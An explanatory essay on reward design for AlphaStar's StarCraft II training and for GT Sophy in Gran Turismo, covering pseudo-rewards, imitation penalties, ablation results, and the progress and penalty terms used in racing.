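Suppose z contained only five items, and a Protoss player's game began with a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator, a nexus and a cybernetics core. (A pylon allows a larger army, a gateway produces soldiers, an assimilator collects gas, a nexus is a new base and a cybernetics core unlocks better units.) If an agent follows the same plan but starts with two pylons, its first five items will be a pylon, a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a nexus.

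Compared place by place, the two lists differ in four of their five items. Scoring the agent this way would penalize it too heavily, since it followed the plan except for one extra pylon. The edit distance is only 2, because deleting the extra pylon and inserting the missing cybernetics core at the end makes the lists match. One edit can't be enough, because two lists of the same length that are one edit apart differ in only one place.

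The table compares this opening with some others.

| What the agent built | Changes that restore the human order | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus, cybernetics core | None | 0 |
| Pylon, pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus | Delete a pylon, insert the core | 2 |
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core, nexus | Move the core to the end (one deletion and one insertion) | 2 |
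| Pylon, gateway, gateway, gateway, gateway | Replace three gateways | 3 |

The last opening is a completely different strategy, an early attack with many soldiers and no second base. Its distance is only one more than that of the harmless variations because edit distance weights every item equally. Over 20 items, a change of strategy usually affects more of the list, so the gap should be wider than in this short example.

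Order doesn't matter in the cumulative statistics, so AlphaStar compared them using Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists of the same length differ. For example, a list might have places for zealots, stalkers, oracles, phoenixes and observers, with a 1 for each unit that was built and a 0 for each that wasn't. If the human built zealots, stalkers and oracles, and the agent built zealots, stalkers and observers, the lists are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. They differ at oracles and observers, so the distance is 2.

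This kind of list ignores quantity. An agent that builds one oracle matches a human who built ten, so it could satisfy the pseudo-reward with that one aircraft and win with ground units. Liu instead describes this part of z as unit counts. If so, having 19 zealots instead of 20 would count as much as having none, because Hamming distance checks only whether two entries are equal.

The timing of the reward also matters. In Liu's account, the replay runs alongside the agent's game, and at each step the program turns the current difference between them into a negative reward. An early mistake that the agent never corrects would then reduce its reward at every later step. A distance of 2 that lasts for 1,000 steps would add up to a penalty of 2,000, before any weighting. If the program penalized only changes in the distance, the total penalty for the same mistake would be 2. Vinyals and colleagues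 say that the pseudo-rewards measure these distances, which is consistent with both versions. They leave the details to supplementary files.

In either version, the agent gets feedback on its opening long before the match ends. Like OpenAI Five's shaping terms, the pseudo-rewards therefore make credit assignment easier, though only for decisions about what to build. An agent that builds everything in z gets the same pseudo-rewards whether it then fights well or loses its whole army in a foolish attack.

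### Balancing the plan against winning

A plan taken from a human replay can be wrong for the agent's game, because the human player chose what to build partly in response to their opponent, and the agent faces a different one.

Suppose AlphaStar sees an early attack coming, and an extra defensive building would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 60%. Ignoring draws, its expected result would rise by 0.6, from −0.4 to 0.2. Like the extra pylon, the building adds 2 to the edit distance. If each unit of distance lowers the total pseudo-reward by 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 and should still build the defence. At 0.5 per unit, it loses 1.0, so it would get more reward by keeping to the plan, even though it would probably lose the match.

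The balance between winning and staying close to a human game depends on the weights. The training program adds up the losses (the quantities that training tries to reduce) for the match result and for the pseudo-rewards, each multiplied by its own weight. The main text of Vinyals and colleagues' paper doesn't give these weights and refers readers to the supplementary files for such settings. Without them, readers can't tell from the description of the method how much AlphaStar's chance of winning could fall in exchange for staying close to a human game.

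The team limited the conflict by activating each type of pseudo-reward with a probability of only 25%. If there were two types, one for each distance, and each was activated independently in every game, about 56% of games would have neither, 38% would have one, and 6% would have both. With more types, for example if units and upgrades counted separately, fewer games would be free of pseudo-rewards.

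Switching the rewards on at random also changes the calculation about the defensive building. If the agent can't observe whether the build-order reward is active, it should choose the action with the best average result. At 0.5 per unit of distance, the building lowers the reward by 1.0 in a quarter of games, or by 0.25 on average. This is less than the expected gain of 0.6, so the agent should defend itself. If it can observe whether the reward is active, it should follow the plan in those games and defend itself in the others.

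Each pseudo-reward has its own value function, separate from the one that predicts the match result. Suppose that in one game the value functions predict a match result of 0.2 and a build-order reward of −1, but the agent wins (a result of 1) and gets a build-order reward of −3. The match result was 0.8 better than predicted and the build-order reward was 2 worse. The weighted sum of these differences determines whether training makes the agent's actions more or less likely.

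AlphaStar uses separate value functions, so its prediction of the match result stays the same whether or not a pseudo-reward is active. A single value function for the total would have had to predict returns that varied with which pseudo-rewards were active, much as OpenAI Five's returns varied under randomized team spirit. The policy still has to balance the rewards against each other because it trains on all of them together.

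The pseudo-rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which is that the added rewards don't change which strategy is best. DeepMind had no reason to want that guarantee, because it wanted AlphaStar to keep practising plans that were not yet its best, and an agent trained with potential-based shaping would eventually ignore any plan that wasn't the best way to win. Even if the program rewarded only changes in the distance from z, which resembles the potential-based formula, an agent that ended the game far from z would keep a penalty that potential-based shaping would have to cancel at the end.

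Vinyals and colleagues describe pseudo-rewards only for the main agents. Exploiters are meant to find weaknesses, and rewarding them for following a random human plan would interfere with that. They return to human play by resetting to the parameters of the imitation network. A main exploiter resets every time it adds a copy of itself to the league, and a league exploiter does so a quarter of the time. But the team also writes that the three kinds of agent differ only in their opponents, when they save copies and how often they reset. Taken literally, this would mean that exploiters received pseudo-rewards too.

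### The penalty for departing from the imitation policy

AlphaStar's training also penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the network that had only imitated humans. This penalty works differently from the pseudo-rewards, although both keep the agent close to human play.

| | Pseudo-rewards | Imitation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the program compares | What the agent has built and what one human built | The probabilities of the agent's next action and the imitation network's |
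| Source of the human behaviour | One replay, drawn at random | Everything the imitation network learned from its replays |
| When it applies | Each type with a probability of 25% | Continually |
| How it enters training | As a reward, with its own value function | Directly, as a term in the training loss |

The penalty doesn't need a value function because the program can calculate it at once from the two sets of probabilities. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If p(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives to action a, and q(a) is the agent's, the divergence is the sum over all actions of

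p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)).

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the agent is choosing what to build next from three options. The table shows two ways training might have changed its preferences.

| Option | Imitation network | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ground unit | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Another ground unit | 25% | 20% | 24.9% |
| Aircraft | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.148 |

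Both agents have moved about five percentage points towards the usual ground unit. But agent B has almost stopped building aircraft, and its divergence is about 20 times as large as the other agent's. If the imitation network and the agent swap places in the formula, the ratio falls to nearly seven, but abandoning an option still brings a much larger penalty than shifting modestly between common ones. This helps exploration, because an agent that has stopped building aircraft can't find out that they have become worth building.

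An agent could follow z perfectly and still receive a large imitation penalty by building the right units but controlling them in a way no human would. It could also choose only likely human actions and end up with a build order unlike the one in z, because human players use many openings. The two methods overlap if the imitation network receives the same z as the agent. The network's probabilities then favour the plan in z, so the penalty pulls the agent towards that plan even when the pseudo-rewards are off.

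### Playing with and without a plan

Vinyals and colleagues describe two kinds of training for AlphaStar. In conditional training, the agent receives a plan, z, and a reward for following it. In unconditional training, it chooses its own strategy. The main text of the paper doesn't give the proportion of each.

The same network learned to play with or without a plan z. To prepare for this, the team replaced z with zeros 10% of the time during the imitation stage, so the network also learned to predict human actions without knowing the plan. When z is all zeros, the network produces a typical mixture of human strategies, which reinforcement learning can shift towards the ones that win.

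Conditional training can therefore help an agent that no longer receives a plan. Without a plan, an agent that uses aircraft badly goes back to ground units. When z comes from a human game with early aircraft, the agent is rewarded for building them even when it loses, so it practises with them in complete games. The match result still counts, so it also learns to use them better. Because the conditional and unconditional policies share the same parameters, much of this skill should carry over. Once aircraft win often enough, unconditional training can reinforce their use too.

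The plans also make the opponents more varied. Main agents play against themselves and against saved copies from the league, so when an agent can carry out many human strategies, its opponents have to deal with many different problems. Vinyals and colleagues also used z for testing. They trained a separate set of agents on 17 strategies, fixing z to hand-picked examples such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base. They then measured how well the main agents performed against these agents.

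AlphaStar used its unconditional policy in the ranked games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where it reached Grandmaster. The policy received no human plan or pseudo-rewards in those games, so the pseudo-rewards could affect its play only through what it had learned in training.

This separation partly serves the same purpose as phasing out a shaped reward. Bansal and colleagues faded their shaped reward to zero, while AlphaStar alternated between games with and without pseudo-rewards. Vinyals and colleagues describe no schedule for reducing the pseudo-rewards, their 25% probability or the imitation penalty. A schedule that ended in zero would also have worked against their stated aim of keeping the agents exploring a wide variety of human strategies throughout training. As far as the paper indicates, the imitation penalty applied in every game, including in unconditional training,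 so the policy that played on Battle.net had trained for 44 days under a penalty for departing from human play.

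## What did AlphaStar gain from human data, and what did it cost?

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human games by training several versions of AlphaStar, each using more human data than the last. To save computation, they limited these ablation runs to one map, Protoss against Protoss games and at most 10¹⁰ training steps, and left out the exploiters. The final agents trained for 44 days at about 50,000 steps a second, which is about 19 times that step limit.

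DeepMind rated each version on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0. The game's very easy bot scores 418, and its Elite bot scores 603.

| Version | Elo | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only | 936 | +787 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the imitation penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with z | 1,540 | +140 |

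In an ablation, the version of AlphaStar trained without human data played worse than StarCraft II's very easy bot. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. The ablation covered only about 5% of a full training run, so it supports a weaker claim, that learning from scratch is extremely slow. A small OpenAI Five run rewarded only for winning or losing did beat a scripted bot, but in a different game and with a different amount of training.

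Reinforcement learning improved the imitation agent by only 84 points on its own, but by 464 points when the team also penalized the agent for departing from human play. This fits DeepMind's view that the penalty keeps an agent from abandoning strategies that take longer to learn, such as using air units.

### What the 140 points measure

On the team's scale, a 140-point lead means winning roughly 64% of games. Adding z helped about as much as adding exploiters to the league, since main exploiters raised the same 1,540-point agent by 153 points and league exploiters added another 131.

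The 140 points don't measure the effect of the pseudo-rewards alone, however. Unlike the version before it, the last version in the table receives a human plan as an input and earns reward for following it. Its opponents also differ, because it trains against copies of itself that follow their own plans. Separating these effects would require a version that receives the plan but earns nothing for following it, and the team reports none.

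The penalty and z both preserve human strategies, so z might have added more if the team had introduced it first. The choice of test opponents may also have favoured z. Of the 57 agents in the test pool, 17 were validation agents that the team had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, and an agent that had practised human strategies was well prepared to face them.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) provides a little evidence about z as an input. It describes a smaller program that Tencent modelled on AlphaStar. After imitation, the program beat the Elite bot in 90% of games whether z held a human plan or only zeros, so the plan made no difference to its strength at that stage, at least against this one weak opponent. If the same was true of AlphaStar, the benefit of z came from its effect on reinforcement learning.

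### Results against people and validation agents

After learning only by imitating human games, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699 in ranked games on Battle.net, higher than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of league training, its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level and higher than the ratings of 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

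The final version played 30 games with each race from anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

The 17 validation agents were a test of robustness. The main agents never trained against them, and the team counted how many of them won more than half of 160 games. The paper reports that the main agents did better against them as training went on. (A figure caption says, if read literally, that more and more validation agents won, but it also calls this a sign of robustness, so the wording is probably a slip.)

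A human player beat AlphaStar with a variation on the cannon rush, one of the hand-picked strategies. Liu, who studied 90 of AlphaStar's replays, describes how the player built two pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual form of the attack, but it divided its workers among the three buildings and failed to destroy the cannon in time. Doing well against a fixed set of agents evidently hadn't prepared it for a person who varied the attack.

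### How much human data the method needs

The method needs human games as well as the StarCraft knowledge that went into z. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation stage works only with a large set of human demonstrations.

Later work suggests that the archive of human replays can be much smaller than AlphaStar's 971,000. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained imitation networks on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three peaked at a win rate slightly over 70% against the Elite bot. Replay quality mattered more than the number of replays. A network that learned from about 17,000 games by stronger players won around 85% of the time. The largest set helped once the team doubled the amount of data in each update.

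These tests measured only wins against a bot. AlphaStar also needed its replays to supply a variety of strategies, and a few thousand games may contain too few examples of the rarer ones. But the plans themselves take very little data, and most of the archive is used to teach the agent to play at all. TStarBot-X drew its plans from 174 human games, and ROA-Star, a later Tencent agent, used 193.

Agents can also learn more from recorded games than AlphaStar did in its imitation stage. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a fixed set of human games, with no new play during training. These agents won 90% of their games against an earlier AlphaStar imitation agent.

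### Did human data hold AlphaStar back?

Liu objects that the reward for following z encourages the agent to imitate people instead of exploring new tactics, and that the imitation penalty also discourages exploration. Liu separately criticizes AlphaStar's strategies as dull and too similar from game to game. AlphaStar built a second base and then produced Ravagers, a type of ground unit, in 93.3% of its Zerg games. Han and colleagues found that in all its ranked games against other Zerg players, it seemed to build only four kinds of unit besides workers.

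An agent with a narrow repertoire can still play differently from people. MaNa and Kelazhur, two professionals who advised DeepMind, thought AlphaStar did. MaNa said it had developed its own strategies, and Kelazhur called its strategies and style "entirely its own". SCC, which also used z and an imitation penalty, used large numbers of landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground, to beat a professional. People seldom use this strategy, though Wang and colleagues say some players have since adopted it.

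Liu attributes the lack of variety to league training, in which the agent learns the best response to a mixture of opponents and so tends towards a single strategy. AlphaStar also received no plan in its ranked games. Its opponents didn't know who they were playing, so it had little to gain from being unpredictable.

The imitation penalty can still limit an agent's strength, especially when the imitation network is weak. TStarBot-X's imitation network sometimes lost to players in Platinum, a middling league, and Han and colleagues concluded that keeping the main agent close to that network slowed improvement. For the last 15 of 57 days of training, they added a penalty, applied only to the first four minutes of each game, for departing from what the agent itself would have done about 12 hours earlier. Progress then sped up markedly.

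AlphaStar's imitation network was stronger, so staying close to it probably limited the agent less. In the ablation, the penalty for departing from that network helped early in training, but Vinyals and colleagues report no test of relaxing it near the end. As with OpenAI Five's shaped reward, it is therefore unknown whether the finished agent would have improved without the penalty.

### Scouting and adapting to the opponent

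Critics who watched AlphaStar's replays found it poor at learning what its opponent was doing and changing its plans in response. In one game Liu describes, its army kept attacking and retreating for several minutes in front of Lurkers, which are invisible until a detector unit reveals them. AlphaStar could have built a detector but never did. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, the paper on ROA-Star, says that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, which left it open to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush.

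The pseudo-rewards could have contributed to this, because rewarding an agent for completing a fixed plan gives it an incentive to ignore signs that the plan is wrong. But each type of pseudo-reward was active only a quarter of the time, and the policy that played ranked games had also trained without any plan.

A more likely explanation is that AlphaStar had no reward for scouting. Sending a unit to look at the enemy base sets the agent back immediately and helps it win only if it already knows how to respond to what it finds. Training on the game's result therefore discourages early attempts, as it does with aircraft. z doesn't help because it records what a player built, not where the player looked.

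Huang and colleagues tested a remedy in ROA-Star. They trained a model on human replays to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned reward for any fall in the model's prediction error but lost nothing if the error rose. As with the soccer agent's bonus for moving forward, the agent can collect this reward repeatedly, by letting its information go out of date and then scouting again. That may do little harm in StarCraft, where players need to keep scouting.

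The team added the model and the reward to their own reimplementation of AlphaStar, trained it for five days, and tested it against four opponents with fixed strategies. Its win rate against an attack with upgraded Stalkers rose from 22% to 52%, and its win rates against the other three rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. It also found new enemy buildings sooner. The agent kept its pseudo-rewards for following z throughout, so those rewards don't prevent an agent from adapting. The experiment doesn't show how much the scouting reward contributed, because the agent also received the model's summary of the opponent's strategy as input.

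Han and colleagues handled part of the same problem with hand-written rules. One rule pushed TStarBot-X towards producing Overseers, which can detect hidden units, after it saw enemy Lurkers.

### What later agents did with z

The best-known successors to AlphaStar all kept z and its pseudo-rewards.

| Agent | Race | Replays used for imitation | Changes to the use of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 309,571 | Counts how many of each unit the agent built |
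| SCC | Terran | 105,034 | Some exploiters also follow a chosen z |
| ROA-Star | Protoss | 120,938 | Most exploiters also follow a z, some with a new build-order reward |

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a smaller Protoss agent that also received a human build order as an input. None of the three teams in the table reports training a main agent without z for comparison, so the 140 points from AlphaStar's ablation remain the best estimate of what z adds.

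Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league, including the 25% chance of activating each pseudo-reward, but generated games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. At that scale, the human plans in z and the rewards for following them were not enough to preserve variety. To remedy this, the team trained extra imitation networks on more human data, using replays that featured particular units or strategies, and started exploiters from those networks.

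Wang and colleagues found that SCC's main agent only partially followed the human plans it was given. Its win rate against a copy without a plan ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on which plan (z) it received. Some human plans therefore beat the strategy the agent used without one, although they may only have been good counters to that strategy.

SCC's exploiters also needed z to learn the reaper rush, an early attack that people often use. When rewarded only for winning, they had great difficulty discovering the attack and carrying it out well. An exploiter became a much stronger opponent when the team started it from the current main agent and rewarded it for following a suitable z. The main agent then learned to defend against the attack, even when humans used it.

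Huang and colleagues call the build-order reward "easily hacked" for plans the agent rarely manages to follow, because the agent can collect most of the reward by building the common units and skipping the critical ones. One of their plans has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and two Dark Templars, the invisible soldiers that the shrine makes available. If the agent builds three ordinary soldiers in place of these three items, its edit distance from the plan is only 3, even though it lacks the units central to the strategy.

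For some of ROA-Star's exploiters, the team replaced this reward with one that counts correct items only up to the first mistake. They also added a training term that pushes the agent towards the item it should have built. They then measured, on six difficult plans, how often the agent built the last item after getting all the earlier ones right. The figure was zero for every plan with AlphaStar's reward, and between 50% and 80% with the new method. This measure favours the new reward, because an agent that swaps two early items fails even if it follows the rest of the plan exactly.

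After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals. It led all three early on but lost ground as they learned its habits, finishing 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. It had no human plan to follow in these games, just as AlphaStar had none on Battle.net. ROA-Star's main agent had trained without a plan only 10% of the time, so much of what it learned while following human plans must have carried over.

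## What was GT Sophy rewarded for on the track?

GT Sophy's main reward was for the distance it had covered along the track since its last decision. It received no reward for winning, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were both rewarded for the result of a game. Other terms penalized GT Sophy for leaving the track, touching walls, skidding and colliding with other cars, and rewarded it for gaining ground on them. The total reward was the sum of these terms, each multiplied by a weight that Wurman and colleagues had tuned by hand separately for each of the three tracks.

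### Distance instead of lap time

A driver alone on the track wants the shortest lap time, but lap time is a very sparse reward. It arrives once a lap, and GT Sophy makes more than 1,100 decisions in a lap of the Maggiore track. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already replaced it with a reward for progress, and GT Sophy's engineers adopted the idea. At each step, the program finds the point on the track's centreline closest to the car and measures how far that point is from the start. If this distance is l before the step and l′ after it, the reward is

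l′ − l,

in metres. At 200 km/h, a car covers 5.6 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 5.6 before weighting. Weaving earns nothing extra, because only movement along the centreline counts.

The rewards for a full lap add up to the length of the track, however slowly the car goes. Driving faster still increases the return, because later rewards count for less and the training program treats driving as a task that never ends. With GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, the return at a steady speed is about 96 times the distance covered per step. At 200 km/h the return is 534, and driving 1% faster adds about 5.

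The formula resembles potential-based shaping, with distance along the track as the potential. But potential-based shaping is designed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and GT Sophy had no other reward for speed. The exact shaping formula would have given the agent no reason to drive fast, so the reward had to depart from it.

Wurman and colleagues also tried the classic alternative, a fixed penalty for every step. The agent trained this way averaged more than 130 seconds a lap on Maggiore, compared with 114.47 seconds for the agent trained with the normal reward. In an earlier draft, which a referee quotes in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team wrote that the agent had not even learned to complete the track.

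Discounting probably explains much of this failure. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 at each step until the end of the lap, the discounted penalty from the starting line totals about 96. Finishing a second sooner changes that total by less than 0.0001. The agent therefore gets almost no feedback on its driving until it is near the finish, whereas the progress reward gives it feedback at every corner.

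### Walls and skidding

Fuchs and colleagues warn that discounting reduces the incentive to brake, since braking loses distance immediately and the benefit comes later. Without a penalty for touching walls, their agent scraped along them instead of braking for sharp bends. With a fixed penalty, the agent either ignored it or braked to a halt and stayed there to avoid any risk of contact, depending on the size of the penalty.

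They got better results with a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, like its kinetic energy. GT Sophy's version also takes account of how long the contact lasts:

−(seconds touching the wall during the step) × (speed in km/h)².

At 200 km/h, touching the wall for a tenth of a second incurs a penalty of 4,000 before weighting, compared with 250 at 50 km/h. The agent therefore has a reason to slow down before hitting the wall, even when it can't avoid it. A fixed penalty wouldn't give it that reason, because the penalty would be the same for a light touch as for a crash.

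The penalty for skidding adds up, over the four tyres,

−min(|slip ratio|, 1) × |slip angle|.

The slip ratio compares how fast the tyre is rotating with how fast it is moving over the ground. The slip angle is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it moves. The formula multiplies the two, so the agent is penalised for spinning its wheels while sliding sideways but not while moving in a straight line.

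Racing rules don't forbid skidding, but Wurman and colleagues penalised it to help the agent learn, because a car with slipping tyres is harder to control. They left this penalty out on Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. They report no experiment that removes either the skidding penalty or the wall penalty.

### The price of cutting a corner

An agent rewarded for progress along the centreline can earn reward faster by cutting across the grass at a bend. To discourage this, GT Sophy's engineers withheld the progress reward while the car was off course and added a penalty for the time it spent there. A car counted as off course when at least three of its tyres were out of bounds. The team relied on the game to determine this, because kerbs and other paved areas beyond the track's edge are often in bounds.

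The weights of a later agent show how such a penalty works. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives progress a weight of 1 and the off-course penalty a weight of 10. The penalty is proportional to time off course multiplied by speed, which is distance, so if speed is in metres per second, the agent loses 10 units of reward for every metre it drives off course.

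Suppose a chicane, a tight left-right sequence of bends, is 100 metres long. A car that stays on the track at 30 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds to get through. A car that cuts across drives only 60 metres at 50 metres per second and takes 1.2 seconds. It then covers another 107 metres before the other car leaves the chicane.

| Reward over 3.3 seconds | Stays on the track | Cuts the chicane |
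|---|---|---|
| Progress through the chicane | 100 | 100 |
| Progress beyond the chicane | 0 | 107 |
| Off-course penalty | 0 | −600 |
| Total | 100 | −393 |

Without the penalty, the cut would more than double the reward. In this example, any penalty weight above about 1.8 makes the cut a bad choice, so a weight of 10 leaves a wide margin. GT Sophy's rule of withholding progress would take away the reward of 100 for the chicane, but the 107 metres beyond it would still make the cut slightly better, so the rule needs a penalty as well.

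On the Seaside and Maggiore tracks, GT Sophy's penalty used the square of the speed:

−(seconds off course during the step) × (speed in km/h)².

On Sarthe, the penalty used speed instead of speed squared. Wurman and colleagues explain that cars go much faster there and corners are particularly easy to cut, so squaring the speed would have made the penalties extremely large. Very large penalties made training the value function unstable, and the team also had to limit the size of the function's updates.

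The Sarthe version gives the same penalty for crossing 60 metres of grass at any speed, because a faster car spends less time on it. The squared version doubles the penalty when the speed rises from 150 to 300 km/h. The engineers doubled the penalty at Sarthe's difficult first and final chicanes, where cutting the course was most tempting, to make up for the weaker deterrent.

Removing the off-course penalty on Maggiore reduced the share of laps that stayed within the track limits from 98% to 90%. It also slowed the average lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, which is surprising because cutting corners should save time. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown. One possibility is that a car often loses grip and speed when it leaves the track, and the penalty taught the agent sooner to avoid this. The penalty would then have helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as stay within the limits.

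### Lap times against the best humans

In July 2021, three leading drivers each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap time on one track. They could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Human's best lap (seconds) | GT Sophy's lap (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
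| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

Wurman and colleagues also compared 100 of GT Sophy's laps on each track with the best laps of thousands of players. On Seaside and Sarthe, all 100 were faster than any human lap. On Maggiore, GT Sophy's average was about equal to the human record. After studying GT Sophy's route, Gallo had by then improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than GT Sophy's lap in the contest.

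GT Sophy normally responds in about 25 milliseconds. The team also retrained agents on Maggiore with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, roughly a human's reaction time, and these agents still set superhuman laps, so reaction time doesn't account for GT Sophy's advantage.

A horizon of under ten seconds was evidently long enough for GT Sophy to learn when to brake. At one of Sarthe's corners, Fraga braked later than GT Sophy and briefly caught up, but then had to brake for longer and came out more slowly. By braking earlier, GT Sophy lost a little distance going into the corner but gained more on the way out, within a few seconds.

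### Gaining and losing ground on opponents

When GT Sophy was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of trying to pass, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. By the earlier calculation, if it could drive one metre per second faster than the car in front, passing would raise its return by only about 10. In a crash, it could lose most of the roughly 500 it would earn by following.

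The engineers therefore added a reward for improving the agent's position relative to nearby cars. Let d be the distance to an opponent, positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if it is behind. For each opponent in range, the reward is

d − d′,

where d′ is the distance after the step. An opponent is in range if it is up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, at either the start or the end of the step. Passing a car completely, from 40 metres behind it to 20 metres in front, earns 60 before weighting.

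Lee and colleagues give the passing term a weight of 3. With one opponent in range, each extra metre the agent gains earns a reward of 4, with 1 for progress and 3 for passing. With three opponents in range, it earns 10. The reward for going faster is therefore much larger in traffic than on an empty track.

Wurman and colleagues made the overtaking term symmetric so that an agent could not profit from letting an opponent by and then overtaking it again. A bonus for overtaking alone would have allowed this, which was also the flaw in the soccer agent's bonus for moving forward. Under the symmetric term, an agent that drops from 10 metres ahead of an opponent to 10 metres behind loses 20, and regaining the lead gains it 20. If that takes five seconds, discounting reduces the gain to about 12, so the manoeuvre leaves the agent about 8 worse off. The penalty also encourages the agent to defend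 its position, but only once the pursuer is within 20 metres.

This protection may have had a small gap on Sarthe. The engineers switched off the passing term in the first and final chicanes so that the agent couldn't earn it by cutting the corner. If this also removed the penalty for losing ground, an agent could let an opponent by in the chicane without that penalty, then earn reward for overtaking on the next straight. The paper doesn't report that any agent did this, and the lost progress would have discouraged it somewhat.

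In test races on Sarthe between two teams of four, removing the passing term lowered GT Sophy's average team score from 19.73 to 14.88. Eight cars share 39 points on the usual scale, so the team went from about even with its opponents to clearly behind. Leaving out the special practice in slipstreaming (driving close behind another car to reduce air resistance) lowered the score only to 18.57.

The passing reward may also have encouraged some poor tactics. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even when the opponent has room to pass it again before the next corner. It also fights to overtake a car that will soon have to slow down for a penalty, when a human might wait and pass easily. In one race, three GT Sophy cars close to each other fell behind the rest. A referee in *Peer Review File* suspected that a short-term passing reward had led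 them to slow each other down with badly timed attempts to pass. The referee was judging from a chart of the race, but the explanation fits the agent's short horizon.

### Fixed during training, revised between runs

Wurman and colleagues describe no schedule for fading out or reweighting any of these terms during training. The practice scenarios also stayed the same throughout. Fading out the progress reward would have made little sense, since there was no reward for winning to replace it.

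The engineers instead revised the reward between training runs. An agent that could race in traffic took 7 to 12 days to train from scratch, compared with ten months for OpenAI Five's main run, so they could test a new reward on an agent that had no habits from the old one. They made small changes between July and October 2021, for example. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes years of design and experiment on the reward function, much of it spent balancing eight components.

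### What later agents kept

Researchers at Sony have since trained agents for Gran Turismo 7 that steer by a camera image instead of exact data about the track. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained to drive alone, and Lee and colleagues extended it to races. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer reward function for GT Sophy itself. The table leaves out collisions with other cars.

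| Term | GT Sophy, 2021 | Camera agent, alone (2024) | Camera agent, racing (2025) | GT Sophy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Yes, except off course | Yes | Weight 1 | Yes |
| Off course | Time × speed² (Sarthe: time × speed) | Time × speed | Time × speed, weight 10 | Time that any one tyre is off |
| Walls | Time × speed² | Time × speed | Time × speed, weight 20 | Yes |
| Skidding | Yes, except on Sarthe | No | No | No |
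| Gaining ground | Yes | No opponents | Weight 3 | Yes |
| Large steering changes | No | Yes | Weight 0.5 | Yes |
| Steering back and forth | No | Yes | Weight 5 | Yes |

All of them kept the progress reward, and none added a reward for winning. The main change was to drop the penalty for skidding and penalize jerky steering directly. With Lee and colleagues' weights, the penalty for large steering changes is only about 0.03 when the agent turns the wheels by 3°, the most it can do in one step. A single step at 200 km/h earns 5.6. The penalty for steering back and forth is much larger. If the agent turns the wheels 1.4° one way and 1.4° back in the next step, it loses nearly 5, almost the whole progress reward for a step at that speed.

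The simplified reward was enough for superhuman driving. Vasco and colleagues compared their agent with more than 130,000 players on each of three tracks. The agent beat the fastest human lap in 94% of its laps on Monza, 99.8% on Tokyo Expressway and all of its laps on Spa. GT Sophy achieved similar times when retrained with the same reward.

Lee and colleagues tested their agent in four-lap races against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in program. It started last and consistently won. On Tokyo Expressway, it won by a larger margin than either GT Sophy or Mikail Hizal, a former world champion. The researchers credit the agent's camera, which shows which way other cars are pointing, whereas GT Sophy receives each opponent's position as a single point. On Sarthe, the agent also beat most of Hizal's results, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than either Hizal or GT Sophy did.

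Sony AI also describes Residual-MPPI, a method for changing an agent's behaviour without retraining it under a new reward. It adds a planning program on top of the finished policy and can, for example, make GT Sophy drive more conservatively using as few as 100 laps of data. An alternative based on further reinforcement learning needed 80,000 laps.

### Rewards written by a language model

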